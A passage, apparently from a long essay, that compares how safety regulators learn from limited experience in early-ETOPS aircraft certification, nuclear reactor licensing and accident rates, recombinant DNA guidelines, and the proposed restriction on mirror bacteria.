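Boeing wanted airlines to be able to fly the 777 on long ocean routes from its first day in service. The aircraft could not accumulate 250,000 engine-hours of service before then, so the FAA created an alternative called early ETOPS. A notice in the Federal Register (2003), the US government's official journal, describes how early ETOPS worked and what went wrong.

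Boeing had to identify faults that had caused trouble on its earlier aircraft and show how the new design avoided them. It also had to design the engines and their systems to prevent shutdowns. For each of the three engine types on offer, one engine had to run through 3,000 simulated flights on the ground, and an aircraft had to make 1,000 test flights. Boeing's data suggested that 95% of significant new kinds of engine failure appeared within 3,000 flights. The FAA compared the faults in testing with those it would expect from aircraft already approved for 180 minutes. Boeing had to keep reporting and correcting problems after the 777 entered service.

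The FAA approved the first version, with Pratt & Whitney engines, for 180 minutes in May 1995, and the versions with General Electric and Rolls-Royce engines in October 1996. Their shutdown rates peaked at 0.018, 0.021 and 0.016 respectively. Only the General Electric engines exceeded the limit, for one month. But significant design problems emerged in all three types after approval, including cracked gearbox parts, a failed bearing and several oil leaks. Some would have stopped an engine, but mechanics found them in time or the circumstances were favourable. During an upgrade under one repair programme, someone left a plastic shipping cap in an oil line, which later forced the crew to shut down the engine.

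The ground tests had already produced evidence of many of these faults. When engineers took the test engines apart, they found parts in the same condition as parts that later failed in service, but they recorded them as minor deviations from normal, and nobody had to investigate how such parts might deteriorate. A closer look at these results would have helped more than further testing. The FAA concluded that a more thorough inspection could have revealed most of the early kinds of failure.

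The flight tests also had limited relevance to ocean crossings. The FAA had asked for a large number of flights because engines fail most often during take-off and climb. Only 91 of the 1,000 flights lasted two hours or more, and short flights often miss faults that develop at cruising height, such as trapped water freezing in an engine's control lines. In 2003 the FAA replaced the 1,000 flights with a programme of long flights and simulated diversions, and required manufacturers to take the ground-test engine completely apart and analyse anything abnormal.

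### A familiar aircraft with a clean record

Early ETOPS depends heavily on a new aircraft's resemblance to earlier ones. A list of past faults is useful only if the new design could suffer from similar ones, and the FAA judges test results by comparing them with those of approved aircraft. The FAA does require tests of technology that is new to the manufacturer, but a company with no earlier airliners would have little experience to draw on, so its engineers would have to guess which faults to look for. Early ETOPS thus uses what Downer calls design stability.

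The third generation of Boeing 737 shows that resemblance to a proven design is not enough. Its engines were derived from a model with an excellent record, and the previous generation of the aircraft already had approval for 120 minutes. Boeing followed most of the 777 programme but left out the 1,000 test flights. The FAA agreed to consider approval after 15,000 engine-hours of service instead of 250,000. Testing revealed no significant design problems in the engines, and by April 1998 the fleet had reached 15,000 hours without a shutdown.

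On 9 May, before the FAA had finished its assessment, an engine shut down in flight. By the end of June the shutdown rate had reached 0.085 per 1,000 hours, above the 0.05 limit for 120 minutes. By the end of July there had been six shutdowns, with three different causes. Boeing and the engine maker worked quickly on fixes, but airlines were adding aircraft and flying hours so fast that new shutdowns occurred before the fixes could reach the fleet. The FAA approved the aircraft for 120 minutes about a year after it entered service, when its engines had run for more than 300,000 hours in total and the rate had fallen to 0.020.

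The clean record had been weak evidence. By the rule of three, 15,000 hours without a shutdown rule out only rates above 0.2 per 1,000 hours, four times the limit. An engine with a true rate of 0.085 per 1,000 hours would have had more than a one in four chance of completing those hours without a shutdown. Ruling out rates above the limit of 0.05 would have taken 60,000 clean hours. The FAA similarly concluded that the absence of serious failures in testing does not show that an aircraft is ready, although such failures can show that it is not.

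The FAA nevertheless kept early ETOPS and included it in the 2007 rules. Manufacturers with at least 15,000 engine-hours of service can still skip the long-flight programme, though they must meet the other early ETOPS requirements and make a shorter test flight. The FAA argued that prompt reporting would let it order repairs or withdraw approval before problems became dangerous. That is reasonable when most faults first appear as single-engine shutdowns, as they did on the 777 and 737, but less reassuring for a fault that could stop both engines the first time it appears.

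### The record since 1985

In 1985 airlines worldwide made fewer than 1,000 ETOPS flights a month. By 2004 they were making more than 1,000 a day. Engine shutdown rates fell by more than half over the same period. Before ETOPS, the FAA thought 0.02 was the best rate the industry could achieve, but by 2007 rates were 0.01 or lower.

The FAA gives ETOPS much of the credit, because the rules pushed manufacturers to correct the causes of shutdowns and airlines to improve maintenance. This is plausible, since the prospect of longer routes gave both a commercial reason to eliminate even minor faults. But engines on three- and four-engine aircraft also improved. The FAA thinks ETOPS helped these too, though without a comparison group it is hard to separate the effect of the rules from general progress in engine design.

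No airliner appears to have crashed because of two independent engine failures on an ETOPS flight. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the calculated risk is right, because that risk is so low that there would probably have been no such crash even if the true risk were several times higher.

### The 2018 restriction on the Boeing 787

The Boeing 787 had permission to fly up to 330 minutes from an airport. In April 2018 the FAA cut this to 140 minutes for aircraft with certain Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines, as Australian Aviation's *FAA curtails Trent-powered 787 ETOPS flights over blade failure concerns* (2018) reported. About 380 of these engines were in service.

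The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) describes several engine failures over the previous year and many cracked blades found in inspections. Rolls-Royce then discovered that some compressor blades resonated at high thrust at certain temperatures and altitudes. Resonance had also broken turbine blades in the Jumo 004 in 1943. The directive explains that when one engine shuts down in cruise, the pilots normally raise the other's thrust to the highest level it can sustain. On a long diversion, that engine might have to run for hours in the conditions that damaged its blades, some of which might already be cracked.

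The failure of one engine therefore made the failure of the other more likely. The fleet's ordinary shutdown rate did not measure this added risk, because engines rarely run at such high thrust for hours. The current early ETOPS rules require at least two test diversions at this thrust on the same engine, but two flights may be too few to reveal damage that builds up gradually. The length of a diversion mattered more than the usual calculation suggests, because each extra hour could add to the damage.

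The FAA acted on failures of single engines and cracked blades, before an aircraft lost both engines. Because the danger was greatest on long diversions, it could let airlines keep flying the 787 on routes closer to airports instead of grounding the fleet. Many airlines had already parked aircraft, though, while they waited for inspections, repairs or spare engines.

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (January 2019) extended ETOPS restrictions to another group of Trent 1000 engines, which had a less severe form of the same problem. By then Rolls-Royce had redesigned the blades for the original group, which powered 170 aircraft. Rolls-Royce's *Trent 1000 Package C ETOPS improvement*, a notice to customers, reports that the FAA later raised the limit for the original group from 140 to 180 minutes. Aircraft with the new blades could return to 330 minutes.

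## Nuclear reactors: too few to learn from quickly

Engine shutdowns are frequent and mild enough for regulators to learn from them. In nuclear power, the failure that matters most is a core melt, in which the uranium fuel overheats and melts. The world has only about 440 power reactors, and decades can pass between serious melts. A single accident can also force more than a hundred thousand people from their homes, so allowing repeated melts is not an acceptable way to learn how to improve reactors.

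A reactor's fuel can melt even after the reactor is shut down. A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction. Operators can stop the chain reaction in seconds, but the fragments of the split atoms keep decaying and giving off heat. Just after shutdown this decay heat is about 6% of full power. A day later it is still about half a percent, or 15 megawatts in a large reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power. Unless a coolant carries that heat away, the fuel melts and may release radioactive material.

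### What a licence relies on

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) licensed the first commercial reactors while also promoting nuclear power. In 1975 a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), took over licensing. A company traditionally needed one permit to build a plant and a second licence to run it. Since 1989 companies have been able to apply for both together.

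Reactors had no service record, so the AEC asked companies to calculate what would happen in certain accidents, such as a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe, and to show that the plant would withstand them. It also relied on layers of defence. Metal tubes hold the fuel, a thick steel vessel surrounds the tubes, and a containment building of steel or concrete surrounds the vessel. Backup pumps and generators keep the fuel cooled if the main systems fail. The first large reactors stood well away from cities in case everything else failed.

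As with aircraft engines, several layers of protection are much safer than one only if they fail independently. In March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to some foam. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables and disabled all of one reactor's emergency cooling systems. Operators kept the fuel cool with a pump meant for another purpose.

### Larger reactors before smaller ones had a record

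The early approach resembled the one that Morone and Woodhouse recommend, with containment guarding against the worst errors while engineers learned. But utilities ordered much larger reactors before engineers had learned from the smaller ones. In 1963 the largest commercial reactor running in the United States produced about 260 megawatts of electricity. That December a New Jersey utility ordered Oyster Creek, a reactor of more than 500 megawatts. In 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority ordered two reactors of about 1,100 megawatts each for Browns Ferry. Utilities ordered about fifty reactors in 1966 and 1967, before Oyster Creek entered service in 1969.

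Reactors grew larger for commercial reasons. Larger plants promised cheaper electricity, and manufacturers had sold several early ones at fixed prices that proved far below cost. But the increase in size also weakened the safety case. Regulators had believed that a containment building would hold a melted core. Around 1966 the AEC's advisers concluded that the core of a large reactor might produce enough decay heat to melt through the floor. A cooling failure could then lead to a breach of containment as well as a melted core, so containment no longer gave independent protection.

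The AEC therefore had to rely much more on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested at full scale. In 1970 and 1971 engineers in Idaho tried it on a small, electrically heated model, and most of the emergency water escaped through the broken pipe. AEC officials argued that the model was too small to represent a real reactor. Better tests, using a small working reactor, began only in late 1978, when utilities were already running about seventy reactors. The tests showed that the cooling worked better than the calculations had assumed.

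The orders also made it harder to refuse a design. In 1972 Stephen Hanauer, a senior AEC safety official, suggested that the agency stop accepting a compact type of containment that relies on a pool of water to condense escaping steam. Joseph Hendrie, another senior official, found the idea attractive but replied that a ban could well end nuclear power, because the type was already so widely accepted. The three reactors that melted down at Fukushima in 2011 had containments of this type.

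### The 1975 estimate

An official study in 1957 estimated the harm a large reactor accident could do, and its worst case included 3,400 deaths. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, also estimated how likely such accidents were. The team examined two American plants and applied the results to a fleet of a hundred reactors.

For each fault that might start an accident, analysts worked out which safety systems would have to fail for the core to melt. They then estimated the chance of each failure from records of pumps, valves and human errors. If a small pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, a reactor-year being one reactor running for one year, and emergency cooling fails once in 100 attempts, that sequence would melt a core once in 100,000 reactor-years. Adding up all the sequences gave a rate of about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years.

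The study concluded that most meltdowns would kill few people or none, and its summary compared the risk of death from reactors to that from meteorites. Downer argues that officials stopped scrutinizing the consequences of a major accident because the study seemed to prove that one was too unlikely to matter.

In 1978 a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The panel could not say whether the estimate was too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Two months later part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

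The study was more useful for comparing dangers than for estimating the total risk. It correctly found that small leaks and operator errors were more likely to melt a core than the huge pipe break that licensing had focused on. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators, thinking the reactor had too much water, cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted.

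### Counting the meltdowns

Two larger accidents followed. In 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine surged in power during a test and exploded. In 2011 a tsunami flooded the backup generators at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three cores melted.

By the end of 2026 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 21,000 reactor-years, about 5,000 of them in the United States. At the 1975 rate, one would expect about one core melt worldwide in that time. Whether the record contradicts the estimate depends heavily on what one counts:

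| What is counted | Events | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many at the 1975 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, against US experience only | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 22% |
| Accidents worldwide, leaving out Chernobyl | 2 | 1 in 10,500 | 28% |
| All three accidents | 3 | 1 in 7,000 | 9% |
| Reactors that melted in those accidents | 5 | 1 in 4,200 | 0.4% |
| The same, plus four partial melts in less common types of reactor | 9 | 1 in 2,300 | 0.0002% |

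The four partial melts happened at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, at Lucens in Switzerland in 1969, and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. They did much less harm than the three famous accidents, but the 1975 figure covered melting regardless of harm.

The last two rows exaggerate the case against the study. One tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so they were not independent events, and the study never claimed to cover French gas-cooled reactors or a Swiss experiment. Even so, some defenders of the industry are too quick to discard accidents as irrelevant to other designs. Downer points out that, by the same logic, they would have to discard those designs' accident-free years too. Downer cites published estimates from around the time of Fukushima of 1 in 3,000 and of 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 3,600.

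Three accidents give a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 1 in 34,000 to 1 in 2,400 per reactor-year, which includes the 1975 estimate. That estimate was probably too optimistic for the reactors of its day, since two of the three accidents happened within about the first 4,000 reactor-years, but half a century of experience has not confirmed this.

### Can regulators calculate what they cannot observe?

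Downer's main argument against treating reactors like airliners is that nuclear regulators have no long record of similar designs to rely on. In Downer's view, they therefore really do regulate by calculation, whereas aviation regulators only appear to.

There are few reactors, and they differ from one another more than airliners do. Some use ordinary water as a coolant, others heavy water or gas. Each type has gone through several generations, and builders adapt even nominally identical plants to the local risk of earthquakes and floods, so lessons from one reactor are less useful for the next. Downer concludes that reactors can be expected to be less reliable than airliners, and that their reliability is harder to know, because mistaken assumptions about them stay hidden for longer.

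Newer designs make the problem worse because their calculated risks are so low. Westinghouse put the core-melt rate of its AP1000 reactor at about 1 in 2 million per reactor-year. By the rule of three, confirming that would take 6 million reactor-years without a melt, or more than 13,000 years for a fleet as large as today's.

Downer probably understates how much these calculations draw on experience. Meltdowns are too rare to yield a reliable rate, but engineers can use records of failed pumps, stuck valves and power cuts to estimate how close a plant came to disaster. In 1982 Minarick and Kukielka, two analysts working for the NRC, did this for American reactors from 1969 to 1979. They estimated a rate of severe core damage between about 1 in 200 and 1 in 600 per reactor-year, far higher than the 1975 figure.

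The industry thought this estimate was much too high. At that rate, American reactors should have had at least seven more such accidents since 1979, and they have had none. Either the analysts overestimated the danger or the plants became much safer. Near misses provide information, but estimating an accident rate from them requires assumptions about what would have happened next. They also don't help with a danger that has left no trace in the record, such as a wave higher than anyone has planned for.

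### What the industry learned after 1979

The fault at Three Mile Island had already occurred at another plant. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the operators noticed the problem in time. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that the same mistake at higher power could uncover the fuel, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

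In December 1979 the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to stop this from happening again. INPO collects reports of faults, works out which ones matter to other plants and tells their operators. It also sends teams of experienced staff to inspect plants, rates each plant and shares the rating with the heads of the other companies. A bad rating can raise a plant's insurance premiums. The utilities had a strong motive to cooperate, because another accident at any plant could have closed all the plants.

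In 1980 the average American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year because of a fault or disturbance. By the late 1990s the figure was below one. Over roughly the same period, plants went from producing less than 60% of their maximum possible output to nearly 90%. INPO contributed to these improvements, as did new NRC rules, better training and commercial pressure. But the drop in shutdowns does not prove that meltdowns became less likely in the same proportion. American reactors have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since 1979 without a meltdown, which rules out only rates above about 1 in 1,500 reactor-years.

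Some warnings still went unheeded. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel in the top of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining held back the cooling water. The NRC had wanted an earlier inspection but had let the owner postpone it. In 1999 a storm flooded part of the Blayais plant in France and disabled some of its safety equipment. France strengthened its flood defences, but twelve years after the storm Fukushima's generators were still located where they could flood.

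Building identical reactors would make lessons easier to share, but identical reactors also share faults. France came closest to building this way. In late 2021 the French utility EDF found cracks in safety-related pipes at one of its newest plants, then at others. It shut down reactors to inspect and repair the pipes, and in 2022 its nuclear output fell to its lowest level in more than thirty years.

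### When prediction fails

Defenders of nuclear power can reply that a regulator does not need to predict meltdowns accurately if their consequences are limited. Three Mile Island supports this. Half the core melted, but the containment building held nearly all the dangerous material, and researchers have found no clear evidence that the radiation harmed anyone nearby. Chernobyl, which had no containment building, released far more dangerous material.

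This reply is harder to apply to Fukushima, where the loss of power that stopped the cooling also made it difficult to relieve the pressure in the containments, and they leaked. Even then, the release was perhaps a tenth of Chernobyl's. Containment clearly helps, but it does not fully compensate for errors in the rest of the safety case, because the same cause can disable both the containment and the other protections.

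The overall death toll is a stronger defence. Our World in Data, a statistics website, estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03. The nuclear figure includes deaths from Chernobyl and from Fukushima's evacuation, but estimates of Chernobyl's eventual cancer deaths vary widely, with some critics of the industry putting them as high as 60,000. Reactors have generated roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so even that toll would add up to about 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, a fortieth of coal's rate.

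These averages leave out other losses. Chernobyl eventually displaced about 350,000 people and Fukushima more than 150,000. Accidents can also make the public unwilling to let the industry continue. Japan had shut down all its reactors within about three years of Fukushima, and Germany brought forward the closure of its own. A country may therefore survive a reactor accident but lose the chance to apply the lessons.

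### What the gate cost

If nuclear power is much safer than coal, a gate that blocks reactors can also cause deaths. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces nearly 8 terawatt-hours in a good year. By the figures above, generating that much from coal would cause almost 200 deaths. Modern coal plants with good filters do less harm, but coal still causes deaths, and like those from the drug lag, they are hard to trace to a regulator's decision.

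American utilities ordered about 250 reactors and cancelled nearly half, including every one ordered between 1974 and 1978. Changing safety rules made construction slower and more expensive, especially when builders had to redo finished work. But many cancellations came before Three Mile Island, as demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected and interest rates rose. The rush to order large plants also contributed, because regulators and builders were discovering problems when dozens were already under construction.

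The Shoreham plant on Long Island was the most extreme case. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required evacuation plans for the area around each plant, and in 1983 the county government decided that no plan for Shoreham could work. The owner finished the plant at a cost of more than five billion dollars but never ran it commercially and agreed in 1989 to close it.

Recent projects suggest that faster licensing alone would not make reactors cheap. NuScale took about six years to get its small reactor design through the NRC, and says it spent more than $500 million on the application. Its first customers then abandoned their project in 2023 because the expected price of the electricity had risen. In Georgia, two AP1000 reactors received their licences in 2012 and started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. Their cost more than doubled to around $35 billion, mostly because of construction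 problems.

### The attempt to speed up licensing

In May 2025 President Trump signed several executive orders on nuclear power. One required the NRC to rewrite its regulations and finish approvals of new designs within 18 months. According to Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026), the orders led critics to accuse the administration of reducing the agency's independence. The next month Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson.

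The first large change was a new set of licensing rules called Part 53. The older rules assumed a reactor cooled by ordinary water, so companies with other designs had to ask for exemptions. Part 53 applies to any type of reactor. According to the NRC (2026), it gives designers more flexibility based on risk analyses and lets them complete licensing in stages. The rules are optional and took effect on 29 April 2026 (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*). Removing irrelevant requirements is sensible, but risk analyses are least reliable for unfamiliar designs, which Part 53 should help most.

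*NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported in July that the NRC had also proposed a 553-page overhaul of its other licensing rules. In November, the NRC narrowed its independent advisory committee's work to new designs and important safety questions (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). That should save time on familiar reactors if someone correctly identifies the important questions, but the 737 MAX and the MD-11 show how easily people misjudge which ones are important.

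Another executive order directed the Department of Energy to speed up its own testing and aim for at least three new reactors to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. The department authorises these test reactors itself, without an NRC licence. Antares, a company founded in 2023, announced the first success on 4 June, at the Idaho National Laboratory. The Department of Energy (2026) announced on 1 July that Deployable Energy's Unity had become the third to reach criticality, which met the target. A fourth, Aalo-X, followed on 4 July, and a fifth, in Texas, had done so by early August. Patel (2026), in *Oklo’s Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality*, identifies the Texas reactor as the first on private land.

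The Antares and Aalo tests took place at "zero power", with almost no measurable energy output. John Wagner, the Idaho laboratory's director, stresses in *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality* (Patel, 2026) that this is neither electricity generation nor full-power operation. Such tests confirm the physics of the chain reaction, but they are weak evidence about safety, because a reactor at zero power builds up hardly any decay heat, which caused the melting at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. *Antares Secures BWXT Fuel Agreement, Advances DOE Review for Electricity-Producing Mark-1* (Patel, 2026) reported that the department was still reviewing Antares's next reactor, which is meant to produce electricity, in late October. Experts interviewed for *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors* (Acharya and Tamborrino, 2026) said that small reactors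 could still be years from supplying much power.

The pilot may nevertheless affect commercial licensing. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies cite an earlier authorisation by the energy or defence department as evidence that a design is safe. Companies must still explain any changes in the design, its location or its hazards. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Reuters that the rule was "not a shortcut", and that reviews might become stricter about the possible consequences of severe accidents. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, warned the NRC against simply copying other agencies' decisions, because their procedures are less rigorous and less open. The Department of Energy also promotes nuclear power, as the AEC did before Congress separated promotion from regulation.

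The NRC was also approving commercial projects. In 2026 it issued three construction permits for advanced reactors, including its first in nearly sixty years for a high-temperature gas-cooled design (NRC, 2026).

Small reactors could eventually ease the shortage of experience. A thousand identical ones would accumulate a thousand reactor-years annually. Ruling out a core-melt rate above 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year would still take sixty years without a melt, but a very small reactor contains much less radioactive material than a large one, so regulators might reasonably accept a higher rate. Three years without a melt would rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000. To accumulate this experience, companies would have to settle on a design and run it before changing or enlarging it, and so far at least four companies are testing different designs.

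## Recombinant DNA and mirror life: restrictions before any accident

Nuclear regulators had few accidents to learn from, and the biologists who began splicing genes in the early 1970s had none. These biologists restricted their own work because of hypothetical dangers.

Scientists make recombinant DNA by using enzymes to cut up DNA from different organisms and then joining the pieces. They can then put it into a bacterium, which copies the foreign genes every time it divides.

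Researchers normally used the bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), strains of which live in the human gut and can pass genes to bacteria that cause disease. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned him to object that the bacteria might spread tumour genes among people, and Berg put off the experiment.

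### The 1974 pause and the Asilomar meeting

In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed a simple way to splice genes into bacteria, and other laboratories soon wanted to use it. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

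Cohen and Boyer were among the eleven signers of this letter. The signers acknowledged that they were responding to "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and might be delaying worthwhile research. They asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, to have the hazards tested and draw up guidelines. They also called for an international meeting early the next year. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that everyone observed the pause.

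About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research should go ahead with safeguards. These should be strictest at the start and change as people learned more. In June 1976 the NIH turned their proposals into detailed guidelines for the laboratories it funded.

### Matching containment to the supposed hazard

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sorted experiments into four levels of risk, an approach that some AI companies later adapted to the capabilities of their models. Each level kept the precautions of the one below and added more:

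| Supposed risk | Example | Main precautions added |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Combining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking |
| Low | Combining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that produces a fine spray |
| Moderate | Putting unsorted DNA from mammals or birds into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure below that outside, weakened bacteria |
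| High | Work that might create a severely harmful organism | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

Participants thought some experiments too dangerous for any existing laboratory. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

The weakened bacteria were a second barrier in case the first one leaked. For one grade of them, the NIH required that no more than one in 100 million be able to perpetuate the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, spent more than a year breeding a suitable strain of E. coli. The strain needed a nutrient that the human gut does not supply, and bile killed it.

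This requirement was easy to test, unlike a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours, because a millilitre of culture can hold a billion bacteria. By the rule of three, a researcher who exposes 300 million of them to harsh conditions and finds no survivors can be 95% confident that the survival rate is below one in 100 million. Researchers found it harder to know whether those conditions resembled a real gut or sewer.

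### How the guidelines loosened

Most participants at Asilomar were molecular biologists, and they admitted knowing little about how laboratory bacteria would fare in the outside world. In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider the question. They concluded that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of E. coli, had lost so many of the traits a gut microbe needs that a few added genes could not make it cause an epidemic. That year, biologists also discovered that many animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot edit out, so a bacterium that picked up a random piece of animal DNA was unlikely to make a working animal protein.

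The NIH also tested the danger directly. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin led experiments with polyoma, a virus that can infect mice at tiny doses and leaves antibodies that a blood test can detect. Their team worked in a maximum-containment laboratory, where they put the virus's entire DNA into E. coli and gave the bacteria to mice by feeding or injection. If bacteria carrying viral DNA could pass on the infection, these mice should have caught it.

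The results, published in 1979, showed no infection from the live bacteria. Some mice became infected when the team injected them with a bacterial virus carrying two copies of the polyoma DNA joined end to end, but it was far less infectious than polyoma itself. Two critics, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon, argued in *Nature* that the experiments had not covered all the risks and had revealed a new route of infection. They were right that testing one virus in one kind of animal could not settle every case. But the experiment was much stronger evidence than a period without accidents, because the team had created the feared combination and looked for harm where it would be easiest to find.

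The NIH relaxed its guidelines substantially in December 1978 and then revised them every few months. By the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments with E. coli K-12. Its advisory committee moved on to human gene therapy. In 2019 the NIH ended the committee's review of individual trials, leaving that work to the Food and Drug Administration and local committees.

Laboratories with NIH funding still need the agency's approval to make genes for the most potent toxins, or to give a microbe resistance to a drug if that could make a disease harder to control. In 1974, Berg and colleagues asked scientists to put off similar experiments.

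### Was the caution worth it?

James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon regretted it and complained that the group had raised a false alarm. The guidelines did obstruct useful work. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to copy the human insulin gene needed a maximum-containment laboratory and had to use one at Porton Down, a British defence research site. They worked there for weeks but got rat insulin DNA because their samples were contaminated. A rival group working with Genentech built the gene chemically, which the guidelines restricted less, and produced human insulin that summer. Patients could buy it from 1982, so any delay to this medicine was probably short.

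No gene-splicing experiment is known to have caused an outbreak, but that does not show that the restrictions prevented one. Thousands of laboratories have since done the same kinds of work with ordinary precautions, which is good evidence that most of the experiments were never very dangerous.

The pause still seems reasonable given what people knew in 1974. It covered a short list of experiments for about seven months, and any harmful organisms that escaped could have multiplied. The later restrictions are harder to defend. Berg and colleagues had asked for hazard tests at the outset, but the polyoma results took almost five years. Faster testing would have let the NIH relax the guidelines sooner, though it still relaxed them far more readily than many regulators do. Morone and Woodhouse saw recombinant DNA, one of their five technologies, as an example of starting cautiously and then learning.

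### Why the pause held, and what the meeting left out

Few laboratories could splice genes in 1974, and most of the American ones relied on the same funder. The technique's inventors also controlled some of the materials, and Cohen asked researchers who wanted a key piece of bacterial DNA to promise not to use it for the riskier experiments. Academic scientists gain little from an experiment they cannot publish, and publishing a forbidden one would have exposed them. The pause was also easier to keep because it was narrow and a meeting was already planned to decide when it should end.

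These conditions did not apply to governments working in secret. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, but the Soviet Union was building a hidden weapons programme that later engineered disease-causing bacteria to resist antibiotics. The organisers had left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda.

They also left out most of the public. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), the historian Luis Campos describes the meeting as messy and dominated by technical talks, with no discussion of who would be affected. He adds that the participants began to settle on guidelines only after lawyers raised liability. The public took part in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council halted some experiments at Harvard and MIT in 1976. A panel of residents questioned scientists for months, then recommended letting the work continue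 with a few extra precautions.

### Mirror bacteria

Biologists are now discussing a restriction on mirror organisms, which nobody has made. Many molecules in living things have a "handedness", or chirality, which means that they differ from their mirror image, as a left glove differs from a right one. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would be built from the mirror images of these molecules.

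Some scientists used to think that mirror organisms would be a safe place for experiments because they would be isolated from other life. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes an earlier proposal of this kind, in a book by Ed Regis and the geneticist George Church. In 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists at a US workshop chose mirror bacteria as an exciting project to fund. John Glass, one of the biologists there, recalls that no immunologist or specialist in infectious disease attended. That year the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants totalling nearly $4 million for work towards mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

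Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, began to suspect that the isolation was itself the danger. In 2022 he took the idea to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that it was wrong. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists, who could not find a flaw either. These outside specialists became alarmed too, whereas in 1977 infectious disease specialists had made gene splicing look safer.

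In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. They included Church, Glass and Kate Adamala, who had shared one of the 2019 grants. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, reason as follows:

- **Food.** Mirror bacteria could not digest much of what natural bacteria eat, but some nutrients have no handedness. Ordinary E. coli can already live on these alone, so a mirror version could too. Engineers could also enable it to digest common sugars.
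- **Infection.** Bacteria regularly get into the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally clears them. Many immune defences recognise molecules by their handed shape. Experiments show that the body has trouble cutting up mirror proteins, an early step in raising antibodies, and does not reliably make antibodies against them. Mirror bacteria might therefore multiply unchecked in people, animals and plants.
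- **Spread.** The viruses that kill natural bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria might then persist in soil and water and keep infecting new hosts.
- **Containment.** Scientists could make the bacteria dependent on an artificial nutrient, much as Curtiss did with E. coli. But evolution or human error could defeat this protection, and someone else could remove it on purpose.

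Adamala and colleagues also consider treatments such as mirror antibiotics, which might protect some people or crops, but nobody could treat every ecosystem. They admit that their analysis is uncertain, but recommend that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They would also forbid making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, but would not restrict research on individual mirror molecules, since these may make longer-lasting drugs.

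### The objections

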